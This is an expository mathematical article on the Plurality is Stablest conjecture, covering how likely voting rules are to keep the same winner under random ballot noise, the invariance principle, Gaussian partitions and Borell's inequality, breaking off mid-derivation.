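# Plurality Is Stablest: which voting rule best preserves the winner when votes are corrupted at random

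## Votes, noise and the claim that plurality is most stable

Plurality is Stablest is a conjecture in probability theory about elections in which some ballots are corrupted at random. Suppose a very large number of voters each pick one of k candidates at random, and errors then affect a random share of the ballots. A voting rule may produce one winner from the original ballots and another from the corrupted ones. According to the conjecture, the two winners are most likely to match under plurality, which elects the candidate with the most votes. The comparison covers only rules that give every voter little influence and every candidate an equal chance of winning.

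Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell proposed the conjecture around 2004, and researchers in geometry, theoretical computer science and social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting) have since worked on it. It is sometimes called a theorem, which is accurate for two candidates, when plurality is the same as majority, and for part of the range of noise when there are three. Most other cases remain unproved, and one natural extension of the conjecture is false.

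### The model

An election has n voters and k candidates. Voter i votes for one candidate, x_i, and the votes together form a list x = (x_1, …, x_n). A voting rule is a function f that takes such a list and returns one of the k candidates. *Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications* (Isaksson and Mossel, 2009) also allows "fuzzy" rules, which return a probability distribution over the candidates and so can break ties at random.

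Each voter independently picks one of the k candidates, each with probability 1/k. Social choice theorists call this the impartial culture assumption. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, adopts it as the simplest assumption available, though it isn't meant to describe a real electorate.

Next comes the noise. A second list y, the corrupted copy, arises from x one ballot at a time, independently for each voter. The correlation ρ sets how closely y follows x:

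P(y_i = x_i) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

P(y_i = a) = (1 − ρ)/k for each candidate a other than x_i

For ρ between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to keeping each ballot with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with one drawn uniformly from all k candidates. The new ballot may match the old one, which explains the extra term in the first line. With three candidates and ρ = 0.7, a vote stays the same with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and moves to each of the other two candidates with probability 0.1. With two candidates and ρ = 0.8, one ballot in ten flips on average. At ρ = 1 nothing changes, and at ρ = 0 the second list is independent of the first.

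The formula also works for negative ρ down to −1/(k − 1), although "keep or redraw" no longer describes it. At that limit a vote never stays the same, and it moves to each of the other k − 1 candidates with equal probability. With two candidates the limit is −1, and every ballot flips. With three it is −1/2, and every ballot goes to one of the two candidates the voter did not choose. Isaksson and Mossel suggest imagining a voting machine whose errors favour votes that differ from the original. Such a machine would be unusual, but negative correlations matter for the problem that gave rise to the conjecture, which is to divide a graph into groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups.

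The noise stability of a rule f at correlation ρ is the probability that the rule returns the same winner on both lists:

S_ρ(f) = P(f(x) = f(y))

For a fuzzy rule, the two winners are drawn independently from the two distributions. Much of the literature on two candidates labels them −1 and 1 and averages the product f(x)f(y) instead. That average equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the winner stays the same, so a stability of 0.6 on that scale means p = 0.8.

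The case of two candidates and three voters under majority rule can be worked out by hand. With ρ = 0.8, each ballot flips with probability 0.1.

- One time in four the three true votes agree. The winner then changes only if at least two ballots flip, which has probability 0.028.
- Three times in four the votes split two to one. The winner changes if the dissenting ballot stands and at least one of the other two flips (0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171), or if all three flip (0.001). That makes 0.172.

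The average is ¼ × 0.028 + ¾ × 0.172 = 0.136, so the noise stability is 0.864.

One might expect a large electorate to drown out errors of this kind. It does not, because voters who choose at random always produce a close election. With a million voters and two candidates, the typical gap between the totals is only about a thousand votes. Redraw one ballot in a hundred, and the gap typically shifts by about 140. Both numbers grow like the square root of n, so the danger does not fade as n grows. (A real landslide would survive the same errors untouched. The model is about close elections.)

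*Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (Heilman, 2022) used computer simulation to estimate how often random changes to ballots change the winner. When one ballot in a hundred was redrawn at random, the winner changed in about 4.5% of two-candidate elections under majority, and in 6.6% of three-candidate and 7.8% of four-candidate elections under plurality. When one ballot in ten was redrawn, these rates rose to 14.4%, 20.9% and 25.1%.

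### Why the conjecture needs two conditions

If stability were the only aim, the best rule would be a constant one, which elects candidate 1 regardless of the votes and so has noise stability 1. A rule that does depend on the votes can be almost as stable. Suppose candidate 1 wins unless candidate 2 gets at least 60% of the vote. With ten thousand random voters, candidate 2 would have to beat the expected total by twenty standard deviations, so candidate 1 wins essentially always, with or without noise.

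Requiring balance excludes such rules. A rule is balanced if each of the k candidates wins with probability 1/k when the votes are uniformly random. Majority with an odd number of voters is balanced, and so is plurality if it breaks ties uniformly at random, but the 60% rule is not.

Requiring balance does not rule out dictator rules, which elect whomever one particular voter names. A dictator rule is balanced because that voter's choice is uniformly random, and the winner stays the same whenever that voter's ballot does. Its noise stability is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k, which for two candidates at ρ = 0.8 is 0.9, more than majority of three achieves. Heilman and Tarter (2020), in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations*, call constant and dictator rules "undemocratic" and exclude them for that reason.

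In fact no balanced rule can do better than a dictator at positive correlation, and with two candidates the reason is short. Label the candidates −1 and 1. Any rule is then a sum of products of votes, each with a coefficient. For majority of three, as O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, works out, the sum is

f(x) = ½x_1 + ½x_2 + ½x_3 − ½x_1x_2x_3

The average of f(x)f(y) is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by ρ once for every vote in its product. For majority of three this is (3ρ + ρ³)/4, so the probability of the same winner is ½ + (3ρ + ρ³)/8, which is again 0.864 at ρ = 0.8. The squared coefficients sum to 1 for any rule that always names a single winner. A balanced rule has no constant term, so every square is multiplied by ρ at least once and the total cannot exceed ρ. The total equals ρ only if single votes are the only terms with nonzero coefficients,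 which is true only of dictators and reversed dictators, where the winner is always the candidate one particular voter votes against. A similar argument shows that for balanced rules with k candidates, the probability of the same winner is at most ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

O'Donnell, in the 2014 survey, calls this conclusion "somewhat disappointing" for anyone who cares about fair elections. The remedy is a second condition, which limits each voter's influence. Influence measures how much the result varies when one voter's ballot is redrawn at random and the others stay fixed. Let f_j(x) be the probability that the rule elects candidate j on the votes x, which is 0 or 1 for an ordinary rule. The influence of voter i on f_j is the variance of f_j(x) when only voter i's vote, x_i, is random, averaged over all the other votes. A rule is low-influence if this number is at most some small threshold τ for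 every voter and every candidate.

With two candidates, voter i's influence is a quarter of the probability that the vote is decisive, meaning that it determines the winner given the other ballots. If the vote is decisive, f_j is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its variance is 1/4; otherwise the variance is 0. Several papers omit the factor of 1/4. O'Donnell notes that the geneticist Penrose introduced the probability of a decisive vote as a measure of voting power, and the lawyer Banzhaf later popularised it. A dictator's influence is 1/4. In majority of three, a vote is decisive when the other two voters disagree, which happens half the time, so the influence is 1/8. In majority of n voters, the probability of a decisive vote is about √(2/(πn)). For a million voters that is 0.0008, and the influence is 0.0002.

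This condition also excludes some rules that are not dictatorships. For example, a country of a million people could let the majority of three named citizens decide every election. That rule is balanced, and it is more stable than a majority vote of the whole country. As the electorate grows, the noise stability of majority tends to 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is about 0.795 at ρ = 0.8. This limit follows from the central limit theorem and a formula that Sheppard published in the 1890s.

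| Rule in a very large electorate (two candidates, ρ = 0.8) | Balanced | Largest influence of a voter | Probability of the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 always wins | no | 0 | 1 |
| Dictator | yes | 1/4 | 0.9 |
| Majority of three named voters | yes | 1/8 | 0.864 |
| Majority of five named voters | yes | 3/32 | 0.844 |
| Majority of all voters | yes | close to 0 | about 0.795 |

Spreading power over more people makes a voting rule less stable. The conjecture concerns rules under which no voter has noticeable power, and the open question is whether any of them is more stable than plurality.

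With three candidates, plurality is less stable than a dictatorship by a similar amount. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) uses a closed formula for plurality in this case. At ρ = 0.4, plurality in a very large electorate returns the same winner with probability about 0.489, compared with 0.6 for a dictatorship.

### The statement

Write L for the noise stability of plurality in the limit of many voters, with k and ρ fixed. In the form that Isaksson and Mossel gave it, the conjecture reads as follows. For every k ≥ 2, every ρ from −1/(k − 1) to 1 and every ε > 0, there is a threshold τ > 0 such that every voting rule f, for any number of voters, in which all influences are at most τ satisfies

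- S_ρ(f) ≤ L + ε, if ρ ≥ 0 and f is balanced;
- S_ρ(f) ≥ L − ε, if ρ ≤ 0.

The conjecture is that for every tolerance ε, say one tenth of a percentage point, there is a threshold τ such that any balanced rule with every influence below τ can beat plurality's limiting value by at most ε. The threshold may depend on ε, k and ρ, but not on the number of voters or the rule. There is no need to require separately that n be large, because a balanced rule can keep every influence below a small τ only if there are many voters. For τ = 0.001, two-candidate majority meets this condition only with about 40,000 voters or more.

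The claim compares rules with a limit and allows the ε because plurality is not exactly the best rule for a given n. As the table shows, majority becomes less stable as voters are added. In an electorate of 1,000,001, discarding two ballots unread and taking the majority of the rest would therefore be very slightly more stable. That rule also has tiny influences. Heilman remarks in *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) that the name "Majority is Stablest" is a slight misnomer for this reason.

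The name is also a misnomer in another way. Khot, Kindler and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Inapproximability Results for MAX-CUT and Other 2-Variable CSPs?*, show that balanced weighted majorities are all about equally stable so long as no voter has much influence. Heilman points out that anti-majority, which elects the loser, is exactly as stable as majority, because if the original and corrupted counts have the same winner, they also have the same loser. So the claim is that no low-influence balanced rule is appreciably more stable than plurality, though many may tie with it.

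For negative ρ the inequality reverses, and plurality becomes the rule most likely to change its winner among those that limit each voter's influence. When ballots tend to move away from their original choice, a rule that tracks the ballots should move too. With three candidates at ρ = −1/2, plurality in a very large electorate returns the same winner with probability about 0.164, compared with 1/3 for two unrelated counts. The limit on influence is still necessary, since a dictator's vote always changes at this ρ and the probability of the same winner is then 0. Balance is no longer required, because rules that favour a candidate regardless of the votes are more likely to repeat the same winner.

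The first formal version lacked this reversal. Khot and colleagues stated the upper bound, L + ε, for the whole range of ρ, but it fails for negative values. One counterexample has two candidates and a large electorate divided into halves. Candidate 1 wins if the halves have the same majority, and candidate 2 wins if they differ. This rule is balanced and gives every voter little influence. At ρ = −0.8 it returns the same winner with probability about 0.67, compared with 0.20 for majority. The misstatement looks like a writing slip, since the same paper uses the reversed inequality for two candidates.

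### Origin and present state

According to O'Donnell, the four proposers came to the two-candidate statement not through voting but by studying how hard it is to split a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. He says they needed exactly this statement to show that a known algorithm is the best possible. It appeared as a conjecture in 2004, and a proof was circulating by the time they revised the paper in September 2005. The version for k candidates has the same role for divisions into k groups. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a list compiled for a Simons Symposium, attributes this version to the same four people and dates it to 2004 as well. At about that time, Mossel formulated a parallel conjecture with normally distributed random vectors in place of votes.

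Heilman, Mossel and Neeman (2014), in *Standard Simplices and Pluralities are Not the Most Noise Stable*, observe that the conjecture's proposers gave no sign of thinking the balance condition was special. They stated the conjecture for candidates with equal chances of winning, exactly 1/k each, because their applications required it.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved the conjecture for two candidates. In August 2026, Heilman proved it for three candidates at correlations from −1/2 to 2/5. The conjecture remains open for three candidates at fixed correlations between 2/5 and 1, and for most of the case of four or more. Heilman and colleagues showed in 2014 that the variant in which the candidates have unequal chances of winning is false for three or more candidates at every nonzero correlation.

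## How an election with many small voters becomes a question about Gaussian vectors

Most of what mathematicians know about the conjecture comes from replacing the election with a geometry problem. The problem is to divide space into k pieces of equal probability so that two correlated Gaussian random points land in the same piece as often as possible. It doesn't involve ballots or influences. The ordinary central limit theorem connects the two problems for plurality, but other rules need a stronger tool.

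### Plurality in the limit

We represent the k candidates by unit vectors a_1, …, a_k in k − 1 dimensions that point to the corners of a regular simplex. These vectors are as far apart as possible, and any two have inner product −1/(k − 1). With two candidates they are the numbers 1 and −1, with three they are arrows in the plane 120 degrees apart, and with four they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each vote for candidate j is one step along a_j, so an election with n voters is a walk of n steps.

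The endpoint of the walk determines the winner. The k vectors add up to zero, so one vote for each candidate cancels out. If nine voters split 4–3–2, the walk ends at 2a_1 + a_2, and a_1 is the vector closest to that direction. In general, the inner product of the endpoint with a_j is (kN_j − n)/(k − 1), where N_j is the number of votes for candidate j. It increases with N_j, so plurality elects the candidate whose vector is closest in direction to the endpoint. The endpoints that elect a given candidate therefore lie in a cone, and the k equal cones form the *simplex partition*. With three candidates, it consists of three 120-degree sectors, and Isaksson and Mossel also call it the peace sign partition.

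A single random step has mean zero and variance 1/(k − 1) in every direction. Rescale the walk to

V(x) = √((k − 1)/n) · (a_{x_1} + … + a_{x_n}).

By the multidimensional central limit theorem, V(x) approaches a standard Gaussian vector, that is, a list of k − 1 independent standard normal variables. The corrupted votes y give a second endpoint, V(y). For a given vote x_i, the average of a_{y_i} is ρ·a_{x_i}, since the rest of the probability falls evenly on the k vectors, which cancel. So each coordinate of V(y) has correlation ρ with the same coordinate of V(x) and none with the others. In the limit the two endpoints become a pair of Gaussian vectors X and Y with

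Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where Z is a standard Gaussian vector independent of X. Such a pair is *ρ-correlated*. Ties become negligible as n grows, so the noise stability of plurality tends to the probability that X and Y fall in the same cone. That probability is the number L in the statement of the conjecture. (In their version of this argument Isaksson and Mossel print a slightly different scaling constant. The slip does no harm, because stretching a cone leaves it unchanged.)

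The same limit can be described without cones. Each of the k candidates gets an independent standard normal score, and the candidate with the highest score wins. Every score is then replaced by a new one that has correlation ρ with the old, and the limit is the probability that the same candidate wins again. Subtracting the average score from all k scores does not change who wins, and it leaves a Gaussian vector in k − 1 dimensions.

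For three candidates the probability has a closed form, which Heilman uses:

L = 1/3 + (3/(4π²)) · [arccos(−ρ)² − arccos(ρ/2)²].

At ρ = 0.9 this gives 0.791, which matches the rate at which the winner changed in Heilman's simulations.

### Rules that are not simple counts

Plurality depends on the votes only through k totals, so the central limit theorem applies. Some other rules also depend only on a few totals. The rule from the last section that compares the majorities in two halves of the electorate uses two, one for each half. In the limit, these become the coordinates of a point in the plane. Candidate 1 wins in the two quadrants where the coordinates have the same sign, and candidate 2 wins in the other two.

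In general, a rule may combine votes in more complicated ways than adding them up. To deal with all low-influence rules at once, Mossel and colleagues proved an *invariance principle*, which is a central limit theorem for polynomials. The classical theorem covers polynomials of degree one, where a weighted sum of many independent variables is nearly normal if no single weight dominates. At higher degrees there is no single limiting distribution. For instance, the product of the rescaled vote totals from two halves of the electorate tends to a product of two independent normal variables, which is not normal. The invariance principle instead compares a polynomial in the votes with *the same polynomial* in Gaussian variables. If the polynomial has degree d and variance 1 and every influence is at most τ, then the probability of falling below any given threshold differs between the two versions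 by at most a constant times d·τ^{1/(8d)}, where the constant depends on the number of candidates. For a fixed degree, the difference vanishes as τ goes to zero.

To apply this to voting, we write the rule as a polynomial, as the last section did for two candidates with votes ±1. For k candidates, we choose k − 1 uncorrelated functions V_1, …, V_{k−1} of a single vote, each with mean 0 and variance 1, such as the coordinates of a_{x_i} multiplied by √(k − 1). Every function of one vote is a linear combination of these functions and the constant 1. The probability f_j(x) that the rule elects candidate j is therefore a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of these functions with at most one per voter. The degree of a term is the number of voters who appear in it.

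Three facts about f_j can be read off the coefficients:

- The average of f_j is the constant term.
- The influence of voter i on f_j is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms in which voter i appears.
- The average of f_j(x)f_j(y) is the sum of all squared coefficients, each multiplied by ρ to the power of its term's degree. Adding these averages over the candidates gives the noise stability.

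These formulas depend only on means, variances and correlations, so they stay exactly true when independent standard normal variables replace the functions V_1, …, V_{k−1} for every voter, and noise stability does not change. The range of the values may change, however. On votes, the list (f_1, …, f_k) is a probability distribution over the candidates, but on Gaussians the same polynomials can produce negative numbers or numbers above 1, which do not describe a choice among candidates. The main task is to show that, when influences are low, the Gaussian values rarely stray far from probability distributions.

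### Damping, then swapping

The error in the invariance principle grows quickly with the degree, and voting rules can have terms of every degree up to n. To shrink the high-degree terms, the proof replaces f with a smoothed version f̃, where f̃(x) is the average result of the rule after each vote in x is redrawn uniformly at random with small probability γ. Smoothing multiplies every coefficient of degree d by (1 − γ)^d. With γ = 0.01, a term of degree 500 shrinks to less than 1% of its size, while a term of degree 3 keeps 97%.

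An average of probability distributions is a probability distribution, so f̃ is still a legitimate fuzzy rule. Its noise stability at ρ equals that of f at the slightly smaller correlation ρ(1 − γ)², for example 0.784 in place of 0.8. The difference in stability is uniformly small across all rules, because damping barely changes the low-degree terms, and the high-degree terms contributed almost nothing before damping, since they were multiplied by a high power of ρ. After smoothing, one can cut the polynomial off at some degree d, because the discarded part has variance at most (1 − γ)^{2d}.

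The central step replaces the votes with Gaussian random variables one at a time. Lindeberg used this method in his 1922 proof of the central limit theorem, and O'Donnell calls the modern version a "hybrid argument" because the intermediate stages mix votes and Gaussians. We measure how far the distribution moves by comparing the average of a smooth test function Ψ before and after each replacement, where the third derivative of Ψ is at most B in absolute value.

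Suppose it is voter i's turn. Split the polynomial into a part Q that does not involve voter i and a part R that does. The replacement leaves Q alone and turns R into some S. Taylor's theorem gives

Ψ(Q + R) = Ψ(Q) + Ψ′(Q)·R + ½Ψ″(Q)·R² + an error of at most (B/6)·|R|³,

and the same holds with S in place of R. On average the first three terms agree exactly for R and S. The vote and its Gaussian replacement have the same means, variances and correlations, and both are independent of everything else in the formula. Only the third-order errors remain.

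The average of R² is the influence of voter i. For polynomials of degree d in variables like these, an inequality known as hypercontractivity bounds the average of |R|³ by C^d times the 3/2 power of the average of R², where C depends only on the number of candidates. One replacement therefore costs at most a constant times Inf_i^{3/2}, where Inf_i is voter i's influence. The total over all voters is manageable because

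Σ Inf_i^{3/2} ≤ √τ · Σ Inf_i ≤ √τ · d.

The last inequality holds because a term of degree at most d counts towards the influence of at most d voters, and the squared coefficients outside the constant term sum to at most 1. The proof works because of the power 3/2. If n voters have influence of about 1/n each, the total error is about n · n^{−3/2} = 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. Errors proportional to the influence itself would add up to a constant.

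Mossel and colleagues bound the total error by B·(10√k)^d·√τ for k candidates. For two candidates they improve the factor √τ to τ, because a ±1 vote and a normal variable also have the same third moment, which lets the argument go one order further. These bounds are loose. With three candidates, degree d = 5 and B = 1, the bound falls below 0.01 only when τ is below about 4 × 10^{−17}.

Others had extended Lindeberg's method to polynomials before, as Mossel and colleagues acknowledge. Rotar' had a qualitative result in the 1970s, which they learned of only after presenting theirs. A contemporary manuscript by Chatterjee gave explicit bounds but required every voter's influence to be small in the worst case, not just on average. Every non-constant voting rule that always names one winner fails this requirement, because some list of votes makes a single voter decisive. Under majority, this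 happens when the other votes are tied. Later versions cover other settings, such as *Invariance principle on the slice* (2015), which treats lists of two-candidate votes with a fixed total for each candidate, where the votes are no longer independent.

### Rounding the result, and why a dictator escapes

The Gaussian values must still be turned into a choice among candidates, and the natural way is to move each value to the nearest probability distribution. This rounding function has kinks, where it has no third derivative, so the argument above does not apply to it directly. A rule for k candidates also involves k polynomials at once. *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions* (Mossel 2009) extended the principle to several polynomials, and Isaksson and Mossel then extended it to every *Lipschitz* test function, meaning one whose value changes by at most a constant A times the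 distance between its inputs.

They smooth the kinks in a Lipschitz function by averaging it over a ball of radius λ. This changes its value by at most Aλ and gives it a third derivative of at most a constant times A/λ². Increasing λ therefore reduces the Lindeberg error but changes the function more. The best λ turns an error of order √τ into one of order τ^{1/6}, which still goes to zero as τ does. Rounding to the nearest probability distribution is Lipschitz because these distributions form a convex set, and projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart.

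Write r for the rounding function, and let G and H be ρ-correlated Gaussian vectors with k − 1 coordinates for every voter. The inner product of two probability distributions is the chance that independent draws from them name the same candidate. The whole argument then fits on one line:

S_ρ(f) ≈ E⟨f̃(x), f̃(y)⟩ = E⟨r(f̃(x)), r(f̃(y))⟩ ≈ E⟨r(f̃(G)), r(f̃(H))⟩

The first approximation comes from the smoothing step. The equality holds because rounding does not change probability distributions, and the last approximation follows from the invariance principle.

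At this stage every point of Gaussian space has a probability distribution over candidates. To get a partition, Isaksson and Mossel cut the space into tiny cubes and divide each cube among the candidates in proportion to their probabilities there. The joint density of G and H hardly varies within a pair of tiny cubes, so the noise stability hardly changes. The candidates' shares of the space may differ slightly from their chances of winning under f, but reassigning a set of small Gaussian measure corrects this. This proves, without assuming any conjecture, that for every low-influence rule there is a partition of Gaussian space into k sets, with measures equal to the candidates' chances of winning, whose noise stability is within ε of the rule's.

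The theorem is about limits and gives no practical guarantee for a real electorate. At best, its error bound contains the factor τ^{γ/(18 ln k)}. With three candidates and γ = 0.01, that factor falls to one tenth only when τ is around 10^{−2000}.

A dictator rule shows why the limit on influence is needed. With two candidates, its polynomial is the single term x_1, which is always 1 or −1. Replacing x_1 with a normal variable gives a bell curve around 0 instead, and adding more voters does not reduce the difference between the two distributions. *Invariance principle on the slice* uses the same function to show why the principle covers only low influences.

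The noise stability falls as a result. At ρ = 0.8 the dictator returns the same winner with probability 0.9. Rounding the normal variable into the interval from −1 to 1, and reading the result as a fuzzy choice between two candidates, lowers the probability to about 0.70. No other rounding could restore the 0.9, because by Borell's inequality, the subject of the next section, no division of Gaussian space into two equal halves exceeds 0.795 at this correlation.

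### The Standard Simplex Conjecture

Low-influence rules can therefore do no better than the best partition of Gaussian space. The Standard Simplex Conjecture identifies that partition. Let X and Y be ρ-correlated standard Gaussian vectors in N dimensions, with N at least k − 1 and k at least 3. Isaksson and Mossel state the conjecture for every ρ from −1 to 1:

- If ρ ≥ 0, then among all partitions into k sets of Gaussian measure 1/k each, the simplex partition has the highest probability that X and Y fall in the same set.
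- If ρ < 0, then among all partitions into k sets, whatever their measures, the simplex partition has the lowest such probability.

When the dimension N is larger than k − 1, the simplex partition depends on only k − 1 of the coordinates. For example, when k = 3, the three sectors of the plane become three wedges in three-dimensional space that meet along a line. The conjecture has to cover high dimensions because a rule with n voters gives a partition of n(k − 1)-dimensional space.

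Unlike the voting form, this statement contains no ε and no condition on influence. Gaussian space has no dictators to exclude, because a standard normal variable has the same distribution as a suitably scaled sum of a million independent normal variables. A partition that depends on one coordinate could therefore equally depend on a million coordinates, each with tiny influence. Mossel and colleagues use this to explain why Borell's inequality needs no assumption about influences.

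The Standard Simplex Conjecture implies Plurality is Stablest almost immediately. Given a balanced low-influence rule f and a positive ρ, the theorem above gives a partition into sets of measure 1/k whose noise stability is within ε of S_ρ(f). By the conjecture, this noise stability is at most L, the noise stability of the simplex partition. Hence S_ρ(f) ≤ L + ε, which is the bound in Plurality is Stablest, where ε is the accumulated error from replacing votes with Gaussian vectors. The same argument works for negative ρ with the inequality reversed.

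For the converse, Isaksson and Mossel turn any partition of N-dimensional space into a voting rule. They divide the voters into N large groups and count the votes for candidate 1 in each. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the N counts are nearly independent standard normal variables, and each has correlation ρ with the matching count from the corrupted ballots. The N standardized counts are the coordinates of a point, and the rule elects the candidate whose set contains that point. A little smoothing of the partition ensures that a single ballot, which moves the point only slightly, has little influence. If some partition beat the simplex partition, the corresponding rule would beat plurality.

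The construction produces some odd elections. Applied to the three sectors themselves, it splits the electorate into two groups and counts only the votes for candidate 1 in each. The two counts determine a point, and the candidate whose sector contains that point wins. A vote for candidate 2 then has exactly the same effect as a vote for candidate 3. Yet in a very large electorate each candidate wins a third of the time, no voter has noticeable influence, and the noise stability is the same as that of plurality. A rule can therefore have the low influence and balance that make it comparable with plurality without being sensible.

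The two conjectures are thus equivalent for every ρ from −1/(k − 1) to 1. For smaller ρ, only the Gaussian form is meaningful. Heilman proved the 2026 result for three candidates as a statement about three sets in Euclidean space, and the equivalence implies the corresponding statement about elections.

The correspondence holds whether or not the simplex partition is optimal. Isaksson and Mossel point out that if the conjecture is false, the best partition of Gaussian space can still be used to build a most stable low-influence balanced rule.

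### Why guess the simplex partition

Comparing the three sectors with an obvious alternative, three parallel strips of equal Gaussian measure, makes the guess plausible. When ρ is close to 0, two correlated points share a sector with probability about 1/3 + 0.358ρ and share a strip with probability about 1/3 + 0.264ρ. At ρ = 0.99, they fall in different sectors about 6.7% of the time and in different strips about 8.2% of the time. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the conjecture is about all partitions in all dimensions.

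Isaksson and Mossel offer several further reasons, which they describe as "moral support". One is an analogy with the two-candidate case, where the simplex partition is a pair of half-spaces, which Borell had already proved optimal. Three equal sectors look like the natural next case. But the analogy is unreliable, because it fails for sets of unequal measure. For two such sets, Borell's inequality shows that the best partition is still a pair of half-spaces, with the boundary moved off centre. Heilman, Mossel and Neeman later disproved the matching guess for three or more sets, that a simplex partition with its centre moved is best.

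Another reason comes from elections with very many candidates. Calculations by Khot and colleagues imply that at ρ = −1/(k − 1), where every ballot changes, no low-influence rule can have noise stability below plurality's by more than a fraction that vanishes as k grows. This is the correlation that matters for dividing graphs. For any particular number of candidates, though, the calculations don't rule out a rule with modestly lower noise stability than plurality's.

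The remaining support for the Standard Simplex Conjecture concerns three sets and ρ close to 1. Two nearly identical points fall in different sets only if they lie near a boundary, so the best partition should have the least boundary, weighted by the Gaussian density. Corneli and colleagues had shown that for three sets of equal measure this is the partition into 120-degree sectors. The conjecture for three sets would imply their result in the limit as ρ tends to 1, but their result does not settle the conjecture at any fixed ρ below 1.

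## Two candidates: majority is the most stable rule

With two candidates, the Gaussian problem is to divide space into two sets, and Borell had solved it by 1985, about twenty years before the conjecture appeared. The best set of any given Gaussian measure is a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a flat boundary. Mossel and colleagues combined this fact with their invariance principle to prove the two-candidate case of Plurality is Stablest, now called the Majority is Stablest theorem. They presented the proof at a conference in 2005 and published it in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2010.

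### The theorem and its constant

For any ε > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1, every balanced rule whose influences are all below a small enough threshold τ satisfies

S_ρ(f) ≤ 1 − arccos(ρ)/π + ε.

For ρ between −1 and 0, every rule with such small influences, balanced or not, satisfies S_ρ(f) ≥ 1 − arccos(ρ)/π − ε.

The constant is majority's limiting noise stability, which equals the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign. To calculate it, take two unit vectors u and v in the plane at an angle θ = arccos(ρ), and let Z be a standard Gaussian vector in the same plane. The inner products of Z with u and v are standard normal variables with correlation cos θ = ρ. Their signs differ exactly when the line through the origin perpendicular to Z passes between u and v. Since Z is equally likely to point in any direction, this happens with probability θ/π, so the constant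 is 1 − θ/π.

| Correlation ρ | Majority, very many voters | Dictator |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.564 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.795 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.955 | 0.995 |

The two rules differ most, in relative terms, when errors are rare. If a small share s of the ballots is redrawn, a dictator's result changes with probability s/2, but a majority result changes with probability about 0.45√s. The theorem implies that no balanced rule with small enough influences can do appreciably better than majority. Bourgain's 2001 theorem had already given a lower bound of this square-root form, but only up to a small correction in the exponent.

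Mossel and colleagues also give an explicit value for the error ε, a constant times log log(1/τ)/log(1/τ), divided by 1 − ρ. The error shrinks very slowly as the influence limit τ falls. Even if the constant were 1 and ρ were 0, a limit of 10^{−100} would leave an error of about 0.02.

### Borell's inequality

Let X and Y be ρ-correlated standard Gaussian vectors in any number of dimensions, let A be any set, and let H be a half-space with the same Gaussian measure as A. Borell's inequality is

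P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ A) ≤ P(X ∈ H and Y ∈ H) for 0 < ρ < 1,

and the inequality reverses for −1 < ρ < 0.

To apply this to elections, let A be the set of points where candidate 1 wins, and let μ be its measure. The two winners agree if X and Y are both in A or both outside it, which has probability 1 − 2μ + 2P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ A). With μ fixed at 1/2, a half-space through the origin maximises this probability for positive ρ, and the maximum is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. For negative ρ, a half-space of measure μ minimises the probability for each μ. This minimum is lowest at μ = 1/2, so the negative case does not require balance.

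### A proof by blurring the set

Ledoux had asked whether Borell's inequality has a short, direct proof based on heat flow. Mossel and Neeman (2012), in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*, found one. They blur the set A gradually and show that a certain quantity never falls along the way. For t ≥ 0, let

f_t(x) = P(e^{−t}x + √(1 − e^{−2t})·Z ∈ A),

where Z is a standard Gaussian vector. At t = 0 this function is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. As t grows, the starting point x matters less and less, and f_t approaches the constant μ.

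The obvious quantity to follow is the average of f_t(X)f_t(Y), which starts at P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ A). But it falls to μ², and the proof needs something that ends at the half-space's value. So Mossel and Neeman replace the product. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function and φ its density, and define

v_t(x) = Φ^{−1}(f_t(x)),

the point on the number line with probability f_t(x) to its left. For two ρ-correlated standard normal variables ξ and η, let K(a, b) = P(ξ ≤ a and η ≤ b). The quantity to follow is

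R_t = E[K(v_t(X), v_t(Y))].

At t = 0, v_t is +∞ on A and −∞ outside it, so K is 1 when both points lie in A and 0 otherwise. This gives R_0 = P(X ∈ A and Y ∈ A). As t tends to infinity, both arguments of K approach Φ^{−1}(μ), and R_t approaches the same probability for a half-space of measure μ. Borell's inequality follows if R_t never decreases.

The derivative of R_t comes from three standard facts:

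- ∂K/∂a = φ(a)·Φ((b − ρa)/√(1 − ρ²)), because η is normal with mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ² when ξ = a.
- The blurred function satisfies a heat equation, ∂f_t/∂t = Lf_t, where Lf = Δf − x·∇f.
- Integration by parts gives E[h(X)·Lf(X)] = −E[∇h(X)·∇f(X)] for smooth functions h and f.

From here on, drop the subscript t. The chain rule gives ∂v/∂t = Lf/φ(v) and ∇f = φ(v)∇v. Since X and Y play the same role, the derivative of R is twice the contribution from X. The factor φ(v(X)) cancels, which leaves

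dR/dt = 2E[Φ((v(Y) − ρv(X))/√(1 − ρ²))·Lf(X)].

Now write Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z and integrate by parts in X with Z held fixed. When X moves, Y moves ρ times as far, so the gradient of the expression inside Φ is ρ(∇v(Y) − ∇v(X))/√(1 − ρ²). The result is

dR/dt = (2ρ/√(1 − ρ²))·E[W·(∇v(X) − ∇v(Y))·∇v(X)],

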